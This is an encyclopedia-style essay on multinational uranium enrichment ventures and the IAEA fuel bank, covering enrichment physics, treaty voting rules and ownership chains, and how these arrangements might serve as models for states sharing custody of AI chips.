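# Multinational uranium enrichment centres and fuel banks as models for shared custody of AI compute

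## Why states shared enrichment plants, and why this is now discussed for AI chips

A multinational enrichment centre is a uranium-processing plant owned jointly by several states, or by companies acting for them. A fuel bank is a stock of processed uranium held for countries whose normal supply has failed. The four main examples since 1970 are Urenco, in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands; Eurodif, in France; the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia; and a bank in Kazakhstan that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear material. In each case governments had to work out how to share a material that fuels power stations but has already had most of the processing needed for use in a bomb. Some AI governance researchers now ask whether states could hold AI chips on similar terms.

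### Reactor fuel and weapons from the same plant

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. Enriched uranium is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 20% upwards. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so commercial plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and separate the isotopes using their difference in weight of about 1%.

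The older method, gaseous diffusion, forces this gas through porous membranes, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass achieves so little separation that a plant needs about 1,400 stages to make reactor fuel. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder spinning at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the operator draws off the lighter gas from near the axis and feeds it to the next machine. Ten to twenty stages are enough to make reactor fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference work, diffusion uses about 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, while centrifuges use about 50. Other estimates for centrifuges are two or three times higher, but still far below the figure for diffusion. Centrifuges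 are also economical at a much smaller scale, and every commercial plant now uses them.

The SWU has an exact definition. Let P, W and F be the masses of product, waste and feed, and let x be the share of uranium-235 in each. Then:

SWU = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Making reactor fuel takes most of the separation work needed to make weapons uranium. The feed needed for each kilogram of product is F/P = (xP − xW)/(xF − xW), where xP, xW and xF are the uranium-235 fractions in the product, waste and feed. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren works through a case with natural uranium as feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste. A kilogram of 5% reactor fuel then takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium and 7.29 separative work units (SWU), while a kilogram of 93% weapons uranium takes 232 kg and 202 SWU. An operator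 who starts from the 5% fuel needs 19.7 kg of it and only 58 more SWU to make a kilogram of weapons uranium, because making the fuel already took 143.6 SWU, or about 70% of the total. This share varies with the fuel's enrichment. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005) puts it at six-tenths for 3.5% fuel and nine-tenths for the 20% uranium that research reactors use.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 93% is done by the time it reaches 5%, because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 5% contains 19. The plant therefore has far less material to handle between 5% and 93%.

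Both enrichment plants and stocks of enriched uranium are therefore sensitive. One large reactor needs about 20,000 kg of fuel enriched to 5% each year, which takes some 2,900 modern centrifuges to produce. Holdren calculates that the same centrifuges could enrich enough natural uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year. Starting from stored reactor fuel is much faster. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges could turn about 490 kg of it into 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one implosion bomb, in less than four days, not counting losses and the time needed to rearrange them.

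The physics of the centrifuge makes it practical to switch a plant from reactor fuel to weapons uranium. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, note that each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush out in under an hour. The operator can then send low-enriched product through the same cascade again and begin to get weapons uranium within days. A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide because it uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, while a gaseous diffusion plant uses some sixty times more. Safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts material to weapons, work by raising the alarm in time for governments to act. Wood and colleagues doubt that a few days would be enough.

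International law does not forbid a state to own an enrichment plant. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but keep their claim to civil nuclear technology. *A New Approach to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Hartigan, Hinderstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a government may do while fully complying with the treaty, such as building up a stock of low-enriched uranium, or acquiring enrichment technology under safeguards and then leaving the treaty. Joint ownership appealed to governments partly because an outright ban on national plants was not achievable.

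### Four arrangements

The first partners came together mostly for economic reasons. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands were each working on centrifuges and concluded that a purely national programme would give them secure fuel at an uncompetitive price. A plant on German soil was also politically delicate in the early 1970s, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, under joint Dutch-German ownership and with an international staff. Eurodif's members wanted fuel for their own reactors. The IAEA group concluded that neither consortium's explicit purpose was non-proliferation, although both came to serve it.

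Angarsk and the Kazakh bank came later, when worry about proliferation had grown. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, taken them to Pakistan, and then sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. In January 2006 Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres, and Angarsk became the first. That September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of LEU. Ruchkin records in *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk* that the offer depended on the agency raising another $100 million and approving the reserve within two years.

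| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1970–71, by the Treaty of Almelo | 1973 | 2007 | Proposed 2006, approved 2010 |
| Partners | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain; Sweden until 1974, then Iran | Russia and Kazakhstan; later Armenia and Ukraine | No shareholders; IAEA member states may apply to buy |
| Host | Each of the three partners; later also the United States | France | Russia | Kazakhstan |
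| Technology holder | The three partners together | France | Russia | None needed |
| What is shared | Centrifuge technology, management and sales | Investment and output | Investment and access to enrichment | A stock of LEU for emergencies |
| Owner | British and Dutch governments, German utilities | Joint-stock company with a French majority | Joint-stock company with Russian and foreign shareholders | The IAEA |

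Accounts of Eurodif's founding differ. The IAEA group counted Iran as a partner from the start, but the American National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* lists Sweden as a founder and says Iran replaced it after Sweden withdrew in 1974. The second account is more likely because it dates the change, though it omits Italy, which took 23% of the output. Urenco now runs a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, but the United States, unlike Urenco's three founders, has no access to the centrifuge technology inside it. Under this arrangement, called black-box supply, the recipient may use the equipment but may not open or copy it.

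Urenco, Eurodif and Angarsk are joint production ventures. Partners put up capital, the plant runs all year, and the fuel goes to partners or paying customers. Some partners have a contractual right to a set share of the output, called a drawing right, and plan their reactors around it.

The Kazakh bank is a reserve of last resort and does not enrich uranium itself. The National Academies describe a scheme IAEA staff proposed in 2007, in which a buyer relies on the ordinary market, turns to promises from other suppliers if politics interrupts a delivery, and draws on a physical store only if those promises fail too. The buyer would also have to be in good standing with the inspectors. Angarsk has an enrichment centre and a fuel reserve on one site, and Russia keeps the reserve as a separate stock for release at the IAEA's request.

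The difference between joint production and a reserve matters when the parties fall out. In joint production, the host can cut off enriched uranium that a partner's power stations depend on. With a reserve, a buyer's access depends on who decides whether to release the uranium. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, were wary of fuel banks because a buyer would still depend on the suppliers it was worried about if the governments that donated the uranium could veto its release.

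### What shared custody of AI compute would mean

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, usually on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Developers measure training in arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that 10^26 operations had become a standard threshold for closer government scrutiny by 2024.

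If several governments agreed not to train AI models beyond some limit, each would want evidence that the others were complying. While chips are scattered across private and secret sites, inspectors would first have to find them. Under shared custody, states would gather chips in declared facilities, and several states would have the right to inspect each facility, use part of its computing time and refuse certain uses. Inspectors could check the chips against a register and check the work against what the partners had allowed. No single state would own the means of training the most powerful models, so none would have to trust a rival's word about them.

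Belfield argues that AI chips are suited to shared custody. Frontier training has relied on huge, expensive and visible sites, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas every item on the nuclear exporters' dual-use control list has at least six manufacturers. There are also ways to check what a chip is doing without reading the computation itself. In one proposal that Belfield cites, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield acknowledges that the argument assumes large concentrations of chips will remain necessary. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken it. Custody of declared chips would also reveal nothing about undeclared ones, just as inspectors at a known enrichment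 plant learn little about a hidden one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. According to another, control of chips by a club of advanced states could deepen inequality between those states and all others.

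A more direct worry is that gathering the chips creates the power the scheme was meant to restrain. The IAEA group used "breakout" to describe a host that expels the foreign staff, leaves the NPT and runs the joint plant for itself. A host that did this with a joint AI facility would gain chips its partners had paid for, perhaps more than it could have bought alone. The nuclear record is only a partial guide, because none of the shared plants came close to a monopoly. In 2005 the world's enrichment plants could supply about 50 million SWU a year. Eurodif's plant accounted for at most 10.8 million of that and Urenco's for 6 million, so a partner shut out of one could at least look for another seller. There would be no comparable alternative if most of the world's advanced chips were in one shared facility.

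### Four tests of domination

Domination, in what follows, means that one state can do any of four things without its partners' consent.

- Can one state seize the asset? The host is the obvious candidate, since its guards and its power lines surround the site. With AI there are also the weights, which a thief can copy without removing anything.
- Can it deny partners the output? It might stop deliveries, refuse an export licence or close a border. Iran owned part of Eurodif and still, as the National Academies note, could not obtain enrichment from it.
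- Can it change the purpose? For a centrifuge plant this means going from reactor fuel to weapons uranium, and for chips, from permitted work to a training run that the partners had agreed to forbid.
- Can it set the rules alone? These cover who may join, who may buy, what the product costs and when the facility expands.

Each of these questions has a legal side and a physical side, and the answers can differ. A treaty may forbid the host country from seizing a plant even though the host's police control access to it. The law may also allow a step that is technically difficult. Any Urenco partner may leave the treaty on a year's notice and could keep its national plant running, but it would struggle to build new centrifuges because, by 2005, centrifuge research, plant design and manufacture were each based in a different country.

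Multinational enrichment plants were often meant to keep partners dependent on the technology holder, the member that knows how to build the sensitive equipment. Eurodif's foreign partners received fuel but never learned how the French membranes worked, and Russia offers the shareholders at Angarsk much the same terms. The IAEA group counted this in Eurodif's favour because it kept the partners from learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Such dependence resembles domination, but a state may accept it willingly if its fuel arrives on time. It also leaves the state unable to judge what the technology holder tells it. When Eurodif had to replace diffusion with centrifuges, the foreign shareholders could take part in the decision, but they had only France's own confidential assessment of the technical risk to their money.

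## Equal partners and unanimous decisions at Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had their own centrifuges before they founded Urenco, so none relied on another's technical judgement the way Eurodif's foreign shareholders relied on France's. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. It gives each government one vote and requires joint decisions to be unanimous.

### Three rival programmes

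European governments had been trying to build a joint enrichment plant since the mid-1950s, mainly to stop relying on American fuel. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a 1983 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the failures. American objections ended Franco-British talks in 1955, and an American offer of cheap enriched uranium then undercut a plan for a plant shared by the six European Economic Community countries. De Gaulle dropped a project with West Germany and Italy in 1958 because he did not want to bring the Germans closer to nuclear weapons. When West Germany and Italy revived the idea in 1966, neither Britain nor France would share its diffusion technology with the Germans. Britain offered them a purely commercial share in an enlarged plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, but they were not interested.

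West Germany had centrifuge technology to contribute. Scientists held by the Soviet Union after the war had returned in the late 1950s with a smaller and more powerful machine. British engineers had an efficient design by 1966 and within two years judged it cheaper to run than diffusion. In 1968 the Dutch started up a test installation of 70 machines, half the planned number because money was short. That November, the three governments announced that they would work together.

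Their motives overlapped only in part. According to *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a history based on official documents, Harold Wilson's government used the centrifuge in its campaign to join the Common Market. It limited the partnership to the Dutch and the Germans to weaken France's leading role in Europe, and was prepared to annoy Washington over it. West Germany wanted to sell reactors abroad and needed fuel to sell with them. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra 2021), a study of the German-Brazilian nuclear deal, quotes the Christian Democrat politician Kurt Birrenbach making this argument in 1980. The Dutch wanted a share of the profits and, as became clear later, some influence over what their partners exported.

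All 70 Dutch centrifuges imploded at once in December 1968, and the Dutch hid the accident from their partners throughout the negotiations. This account comes from a 2020 history of Urenco by Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre critical of the industry. In 1973 the partnership's own evaluators rejected the Dutch design, and Almelo switched to a German one. The Dutch vote was unaffected because the treaty ties votes to membership, not to contributions.

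### One vote each

The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), covers ownership in Article I, which lets each of the three governments, or a company it nominates, take part in the joint enterprises "on a basis of equality of interest" with the others. Article II creates a Joint Committee in which each government has one representative and one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. The chair passes to a different government every year, and the three governments split the administrative costs equally.

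The committee's powers cover most ways one partner might try to run the enterprise for its own benefit. A blocked vote leaves existing arrangements in place, so the effect of a refusal depends on what those arrangements are.

| Question before the Joint Committee | Result if one government refuses |
|---|---|
| Exporting equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries | No export |
| Passing information, or a licence to use it, outside the three countries | The information stays inside |
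| Choosing the site of a major plant | No plant there |
| Changing the make-up of the joint companies | The existing partners and shares remain |
| Changing safeguards or secrecy arrangements | The existing arrangements continue |
| Giving the companies a binding directive | The companies carry on as before |

A government can therefore prevent something new much more easily than it can stop something already under way. The companies must obey the committee's directives, but issuing one takes three votes.

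Article III prevents partners from bypassing the committee by barring them from using gas centrifuges commercially outside the partnership or helping anyone else to do so. A government that wants to do new commercial research must first offer it to the joint companies and wait four months for an answer. If the companies decline and the government goes ahead alone, it must offer them the results on fair terms and wait another four months before using the results itself. The article also requires the companies to try to meet orders from all three countries, so a partner has less reason to set up its own supply.

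Disputes go first to the Joint Committee and then to direct talks between the governments. If those fail, a government involved in the dispute can ask for arbitration by a panel of three. Two governments on the same side appoint one member between them, so the third is not outnumbered. The two appointed members choose a chairman, and the President of the European Court of Human Rights can fill any empty seat. The panel decides by majority, and there is no appeal. Arbitration is the only point in the treaty at which a partner can lose a vote, and any other partner can block it by objecting "on security grounds". The treaty does not define those grounds or provide for any review of them. Because the partnership depends on secret machinery, a government could probably find such grounds in almost any serious dispute.

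### The company under the committee

The committee does not run the business. Urenco is an English company with a board and shareholders. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British government holds one third through Enrichment Investments Limited, the Dutch government holds one third through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third in equal parts. In November 2026, BÖRSE ONLINE carried a dpa-AFX news agency report that the German government planned to buy the utilities' third, but the ministries concerned would not confirm it.

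The board deals with strategy, money and customers. According to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), it needs the committee's approval for any plan that touches a matter the treaty reserves to governments. The two bodies are separate enough that Germany's government has had a full vote on the committee without owning any shares, while the German utilities have owned a third of the shares without having a seat on the committee. An outsider who bought shares in Urenco would likewise gain influence over the board, but could not have a plant built in its own country unless all three governments agreed.

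### The Brazilian order

Brazil strained these arrangements more than any other customer whose case is public. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply it with a complete nuclear industry, from enrichment to reprocessing. Brazil was then a military dictatorship and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Brazil first wanted Urenco's centrifuge, but exporting it required the consent of all three partners, and Britain and the Netherlands refused. West Germany then offered the jet nozzle, a process from a research centre in Karlsruhe that separates isotopes by driving the gas at speed round a tight curve. The Treaty of Almelo covers only gas centrifuges, so the partners had no vote on nozzles and Britain could only protest. West German officials maintained that the process was too inefficient to be useful for bombs. As Bandarra notes, South Africa, which had licensed the same technology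 in 1974, later proved them wrong. The veto kept the centrifuge out of Brazil without stopping West Germany from selling enrichment technology there, although West Germany never supplied an enrichment plant.

Brazil would also need fuel until its own enrichment worked, so Urenco was to supply two reactors, Angra II and III, from 1981. This was the company's first large export contract and required a considerable expansion of the plant at Almelo. According to Bannink, the Dutch government consented in the Joint Committee in March 1976. But it then withheld its own export authorisation. It wanted Brazil to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first, since even under full inspection Brazil might use reprocessed plutonium for a crude bomb, as India had done in 1974. The smallest party in the Dutch coalition was threatening to bring the cabinet down over the issue.

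Britain and West Germany both threatened to leave the treaty in 1981, as soon as its terms allowed, and West Germany warned that it would build a plant at home if the Dutch did not expand Almelo soon. At the end of 1977, a new Dutch cabinet accepted weaker conditions than it had wanted. Parliament approved the expansion a few weeks later but asked for firmer controls on Brazil's plutonium. That February, the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978) found that the Dutch had little leverage, because Britain and West Germany would probably now supply Brazil on their own, even if that destroyed the consortium. If the Dutch had refused to enlarge Almelo, their partners could have claimed enormous damages. Some West German businessmen were disappointed that the Dutch had approved the expansion, since a refusal would have been an excuse to push the Dutch out.

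Britain's energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament in March that he saw no need for a British veto (Hansard, 1978). In May a Foreign Office minister was still reporting "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, the Germans and the Brazilians (Hansard, 1978). The Dutch parliament accepted the deal at the end of June. On 1 September, Dutch and Brazilian diplomats exchanged notes on safeguards, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1978).

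Two and a half years after the committee's approval, the Dutch had obtained West German supervision of the plutonium store in Brazil, access to it for themselves and the British on request, and notice from West Germany whenever related material moved. They had not obtained Brazil's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came only in 1998. Britain and West Germany did not go ahead without the Dutch, so the CIA's forecast was too pessimistic and Dutch consent evidently mattered to them. How much it mattered depended on what they stood to lose by breaking up the partnership. They could credibly threaten to do so because they had plants of their own, or plans for one, while the Dutch feared losing the expansion at Almelo.

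### Plants in three countries

Urenco's plants are spread out partly because the programmes began separately. In 1969 the partners agreed that each country would have its own pilot plant. The British put theirs at Capenhurst, where they already had a diffusion plant, and the German one went to Almelo for the political reasons described earlier. West Germany meant this to be temporary. Bannink reports that the Joint Committee secretly agreed in 1974, and again in 1977, that a plant could be built in Germany once Urenco's total capacity reached 2 million SWU a year. Dutch members of parliament did not know this when they approved the larger Almelo plant in June 1978, and believed they were preventing a plant in Germany. The Dutch government agreed to a German plant that December, and it opened in 1985 at Gronau, 40 km from Almelo.

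Until 1993 the plants were more or less national, and Urenco was mainly their joint sales office. A host that seized its plant would have been taking something it already largely controlled. A reorganisation in 1993 made Urenco the owner of every plant, so each partner now has a one-third interest in the plants on the others' territory, which it could lose by seizing its own. Bannink's figures for about 2018 are 5.2 million SWU a year at Almelo, 4.9 million at the American plant in New Mexico and 4.6 million at Capenhurst, with a licence for up to 4.5 million at Gronau. One third of the total is about 6.4 million, so a partner that seized the plant on its own territory and forfeited its stake in the rest would have less capacity than its current share.

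That calculation would restrain a government interested in selling fuel but would do little to restrain one that wanted a bomb, since a small part of any of these plants would be enough to make one. Spreading the sites has also put full-scale enrichment plants in two countries without nuclear weapons, while a single shared site would have put a plant in at most one.

Having several sites also weakens a host country's power over customers. In April 1981 Urenco announced that Capenhurst, not Almelo, would enrich the uranium for Brazil. Bannink gives no reason for the change, but after it the Dutch could not have stopped the deliveries just by refusing to let uranium leave Almelo. Hosts still have the ordinary power to license plants on their territory. After 1988 the highest Dutch administrative court annulled several of Almelo's permits, and for years the plant depended on temporary ones.

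### Outside the reach of a veto

Unanimity has worked well as a guard against one partner setting the rules alone. There is no known case of two governments forcing a committee decision on the third, and the treaty itself can be amended only if all three accept the change in writing. But unanimity also slows decisions. When France joined the centrifuge business under a further treaty in 2005, Britain and Germany ratified it quickly, but the Dutch parliament debated it for two years, as Hibbs and Rengifo record. Attempts to sell the company stalled for even longer, again largely over the controls that governments wanted to keep.

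The veto is much less useful for stopping existing business. From 1977 Capenhurst and Almelo enriched uranium from Namibia, which South Africa was occupying in defiance of the United Nations. The Dutch government accepted the UN decree against trade in Namibian resources, but its two partners did not recognise the authority of the body that had issued it. The committee's list of powers does not plainly cover where a customer's uranium was mined. Even if it did, a directive to stop would have needed the votes of the two governments that saw no legal objection.

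A government also cannot veto something it has not heard about. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, but the Dutch did not report his theft to the Joint Committee until June 1979, after newspapers had covered the story. A British minister told Parliament that he had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay.

Article III also has a gap, since it bars only commercial work outside the partnership. In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to support its plan to make reactor fuel for defence purposes. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the treaty gives the other governments no explicit power to prevent a separate British military plant or to deny it centrifuges. They could still block the supply as owners. The centrifuges come from a company owned half by Urenco and half by the French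 firm Orano, and a partner government could instruct its representatives there to vote against the supply.

Such a vote would be an internal company matter, and the public might never learn of it. The Joint Committee is no more open. When the Laka Foundation sued for some of the committee's papers, Amsterdam judges ruled that the treaty's secrecy provisions override Dutch law on access to documents, with no time limit. The known deadlocks are those that reached a parliament, a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service, and there may have been others.

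## Votes by shareholding at Eurodif and Angarsk

At Eurodif and the Angarsk centre, both joint-stock companies, a partner's influence depends on how many shares it holds, whereas each Urenco government has one vote. The host states of Eurodif and Angarsk also owned the technology, and each either held most of the votes or could get a majority through a company it controlled.

### A European project under French law

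In late 1969 the French president, Georges Pompidou, proposed that European countries build an enrichment plant together, using the diffusion process that France already operated at Pierrelatte. Partners from six countries began a joint study in February 1972, and Spanish and Swedish partners joined later, according to the Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst met betrekking tot EURODIF* (1980), a bill approving a convention between Eurodif's governments. The British, West German and Dutch partners dropped out that December to concentrate on centrifuges. Valade (1980), in *Avis présenté au nom de la Commission des Affaires Économiques*, dates Eurodif's founding to 27 November 1973 and includes Italy among the founders. Sweden left shortly afterwards because its government changed its policy on nuclear investment.

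Iran held its interest in Eurodif through a holding company, Sofidif, under an arrangement that the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) traced to a 1974 Franco-Iranian agreement. France owned 60% of Sofidif and Iran 40%, and Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran therefore had a 10% interest in Eurodif but held none of its shares directly.

Heon (1980), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des Finances*, reports that some of Eurodif's partners first wanted it to be a "joint undertaking" under the Euratom treaty, the European Community's agreement on nuclear energy. That status would have exempted it from all taxes. They settled for an ordinary French company, with tax exemptions that France granted partly to attract the plant.

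France's bargaining power over the site came from its technology. Genton (1980), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that the Belgian and Italian sites had been at least as good as the French one, and that Italy had offered larger tax concessions. France secured Tricastin, next to Pierrelatte, only because its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) used all its influence as promoter of the project and owner of the process. The Italians resented this. Genton estimated that French firms received three quarters of the 15 billion francs spent on construction. Building in France also made it easier to keep the membrane design secret, and meant that Italy, Spain and Belgium, rather than France, took on the political risk of having such an important plant abroad.

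### Who sat on the boards

Eurodif's shareholders divided the ten seats on its supervisory board in proportion to their holdings. The supervisory board appointed and oversaw an executive board of up to five people, who served four-year terms. In 1980 a Belgian chaired the supervisory board and another sat on the executive board, so the smaller partners did hold senior posts.

The National Academies note that Eurodif's foreign partners took part in decisions at board level but did not help to operate the Tricastin plant. In 1976 Eurodif set up a subsidiary, Eurodif-Production, to run it. The subsidiary's board consisted of Eurodif's executive board and a senior figure from the CEA, and its managing director had previously run Pierrelatte.

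The French and Belgian parliamentary papers describe these bodies without giving the majorities they needed for decisions. The company's statutes may have required more than a simple majority for some decisions, which would have given the smaller partners more protection than their shares suggest. Any calculation of voting power therefore has to assume a voting threshold.

### What an 11% share was worth

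The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a partner's vote can decide the outcome. For each partner, one lists every possible group of the other partners and asks whether the group loses without that partner and wins with it. Each time this happens, the partner has a "swing". If η(i) is the number of swings that partner i has, its index is:

β(i) = η(i) / [η(1) + η(2) + … + η(n)]

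Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes the shares from a 1977 report by two enrichment specialists at Oak Ridge in the United States. France held 28%, Italy 25%, Sofidif 25%, Spain 11% and Belgium 11%. As an illustration, the calculation below assumes that each share carried one vote and that a decision needed more than 50% of the votes. It does not reconstruct Eurodif's actual rules.

If Sofidif had voted independently of France, Belgium would have had only one swing. Italy and Sofidif together held exactly 50%, so adding Belgium's 11% gave them a majority. In every other case, Belgium's partners either had a majority without it or still fell short with it. Spain also had one swing, France had nine, and Italy and Sofidif had seven each, making 25 in all. Belgium's index was therefore 1/25, or 4%, although it had paid for 11% of the company.

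France, Spain and Belgium together also held exactly 50%. Neither half could outvote the other, so France would have needed the support of Italy or Sofidif to win any vote.

Sofidif was unlikely to vote independently of France, however. France owned 60% of it and could outvote Iran, which owned 40%, in any ordinary vote. Iran could have influenced Sofidif's vote only if Sofidif's rules had required both shareholders to agree. If France decided how Sofidif voted, it controlled 28% + 25% = 53% of Eurodif's votes and could carry any ordinary decision alone. France's economic interest in Eurodif was smaller, at 28% + (60% × 25%) = 43%.

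Without the holding company, Iran would own its 10% of Eurodif directly and France would own the other 15% in its own name. Each country's investment would be the same, but France would have 43% of the votes and need at least one partner to reach a majority. Any of the other four shareholders would be enough, so Italy with 25% and Iran with 10% would have equal power.

| Partner | Economic interest, 1977 | Voting power if Sofidif is independent | Voting power if France controls Sofidif | Voting power if Iran holds 10% directly |
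|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 36% | 100% | 64% |
| Italy | 25% | 28% | 0% | 9% |
| Spain | 11% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Belgium | 11% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Iran | 10% | Depends on Sofidif's rules | 0% | 9% |
| Sofidif | Counted under France and Iran | 28% | France casts its votes | Does not exist |

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic because the other four partners depended on France for technology. If anything, this assumption understates France's influence. Italy, which had a quarter of the shares in 1977, had failed to win the plant in 1974 despite a good site and better tax terms.

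### Control through a chain of companies

A shareholder controls a chain of companies if it has a majority at each link, but its economic interest is the product of its shares along the way. It can therefore control a much larger share of the votes than its share of the capital. France's 60% of Sofidif represented only 15% of Eurodif's capital, but on the assumptions above it gave France control of Sofidif's 25% of the votes, which turned France's minority in Eurodif into a majority.

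Sofidif did little more than sit on Eurodif's supervisory board, collect dividends and pass them on to its own two shareholders, according to a description the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs quoted in 2007. By then, after a long dispute with France, Iran had no right to any enriched uranium, but it still owned 40% of Sofidif.

In 1975 the partners set up Coredif, a consortium to study demand and build a second plant if the results justified it. Barzashka gives the shares in Coredif as 51% for Eurodif, 29% for France and 20% for Iran. Eurodif's 51% was enough to decide an ordinary vote, so whoever controlled Sofidif could control Eurodif and, through it, Coredif. Iran's direct and indirect holdings gave it an economic interest in Coredif of 20% + (10% × 51%), or about 25%. Under simple majority voting, that interest would have given Iran no power to decide anything in the second project.

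### Italy reduces its share

Italy's reactor programme fell behind, so Italy no longer needed all the enrichment that came with its 25% share. In 1980 it reduced its holding to 16.25%, and France's direct share rose from about 28% to 36.5%. Including its part of Sofidif, France now had an economic interest of 51.5%, so it could claim to own most of the company without relying on Sofidif's extra votes.

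The sale could also have weakened Spain and Belgium, which had sold nothing. Under French Business Law's *Article L225-96*, only an extraordinary shareholders' meeting may change a company's statutes today. If Eurodif needed a two-thirds majority for such a change, and France cast Sofidif's votes, Italy could have blocked a change in 1977 with the help of either Spain or Belgium, since Italy's 25% and the partner's 11% made 36%, more than a third. After 1980, Italy and either partner had only 27% together, so all three would have needed to vote against a change to block it.

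Today's law also bars the meeting from increasing shareholders' commitments. A rule like that protects a small partner from paying for an expansion it voted against, but does not let the partner block it.

### What the governments kept out of the company's hands

Italy had more success withholding its signature. The governments had been negotiating a convention to give Eurodif's tax exemptions a legal basis and set non-proliferation terms, and Italy refused to sign while its request for a smaller share was unresolved. Genton thought Italy was also protesting against the late addition of a 50-million-franc payment from Eurodif to local authorities around Tricastin. France, Belgium and Spain signed without Italy on 20 March 1980, and Italy decided to join afterwards.

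Under the convention, every member government had to consent to any amendment and to the admission of any new member government, regardless of how many shares its company held. The Belgian government explained the admission rule as a precaution against being bound to a state it considered politically unsuitable.

Unanimity also protected the plant's purpose. The governments agreed that Eurodif's installations would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives. France already made material for its nuclear weapons elsewhere, but even with a majority of shares, it could not lawfully do so at Tricastin unless its partners agreed to change the text.

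If two governments disagreed about the convention, either could take the dispute to a panel of three arbitrators, whose chairman could not share a nationality with either side. The president of the International Chamber of Commerce would decide disputes between three or more governments. Disputes over the main non-proliferation clauses followed the procedures in the members' safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Unlike the Treaty of Almelo, the convention did not let a government stop arbitration by citing its security.

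This limited France considerably, but the convention gave governments no vote on prices, production or expansion, which the company still decided. The three governments also signed it late, when Eurodif had existed for more than six years and Tricastin had been producing since 1979. Genton complained that the French parliament was being asked to approve an accomplished fact. The foreign partners had even less room to bargain, because by then they had paid for much of the plant.

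### The Angarsk company

The Angarsk centre grew out of Russia's November 2005 proposal that Iran become joint owner of an enrichment venture on Russian soil, which Iran turned down. Loukianova, in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, describes how Russian officials then widened the idea into Putin's network of international centres. Russia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement in May 2007 and registered the centre as a company under Russian law that September.

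Tenex, the Russian state company that trades in nuclear fuel, began with 90% of the Angarsk centre's shares, and the Kazakh state company Kazatomprom took 10%. US Embassy Moscow's *Angarsk International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007), a cable sent that November, reported that Kazakhstan had not yet paid for its stake. Tenex's director told American diplomats that new partners would buy shares from Tenex, which aimed eventually to reduce its holding to 51%. Armenia and Ukraine were each to take 10%, but in late 2008 Russia had found no buyer for the remaining 19% that Tenex aimed to sell. Both countries later became members, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*.

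Shareholders got priority access to enrichment and a share of any profit. Customers did not have to buy shares, and Tenex was considering subsidised prices to attract them, so a country that only wanted fuel had little financial reason to become a shareholder.

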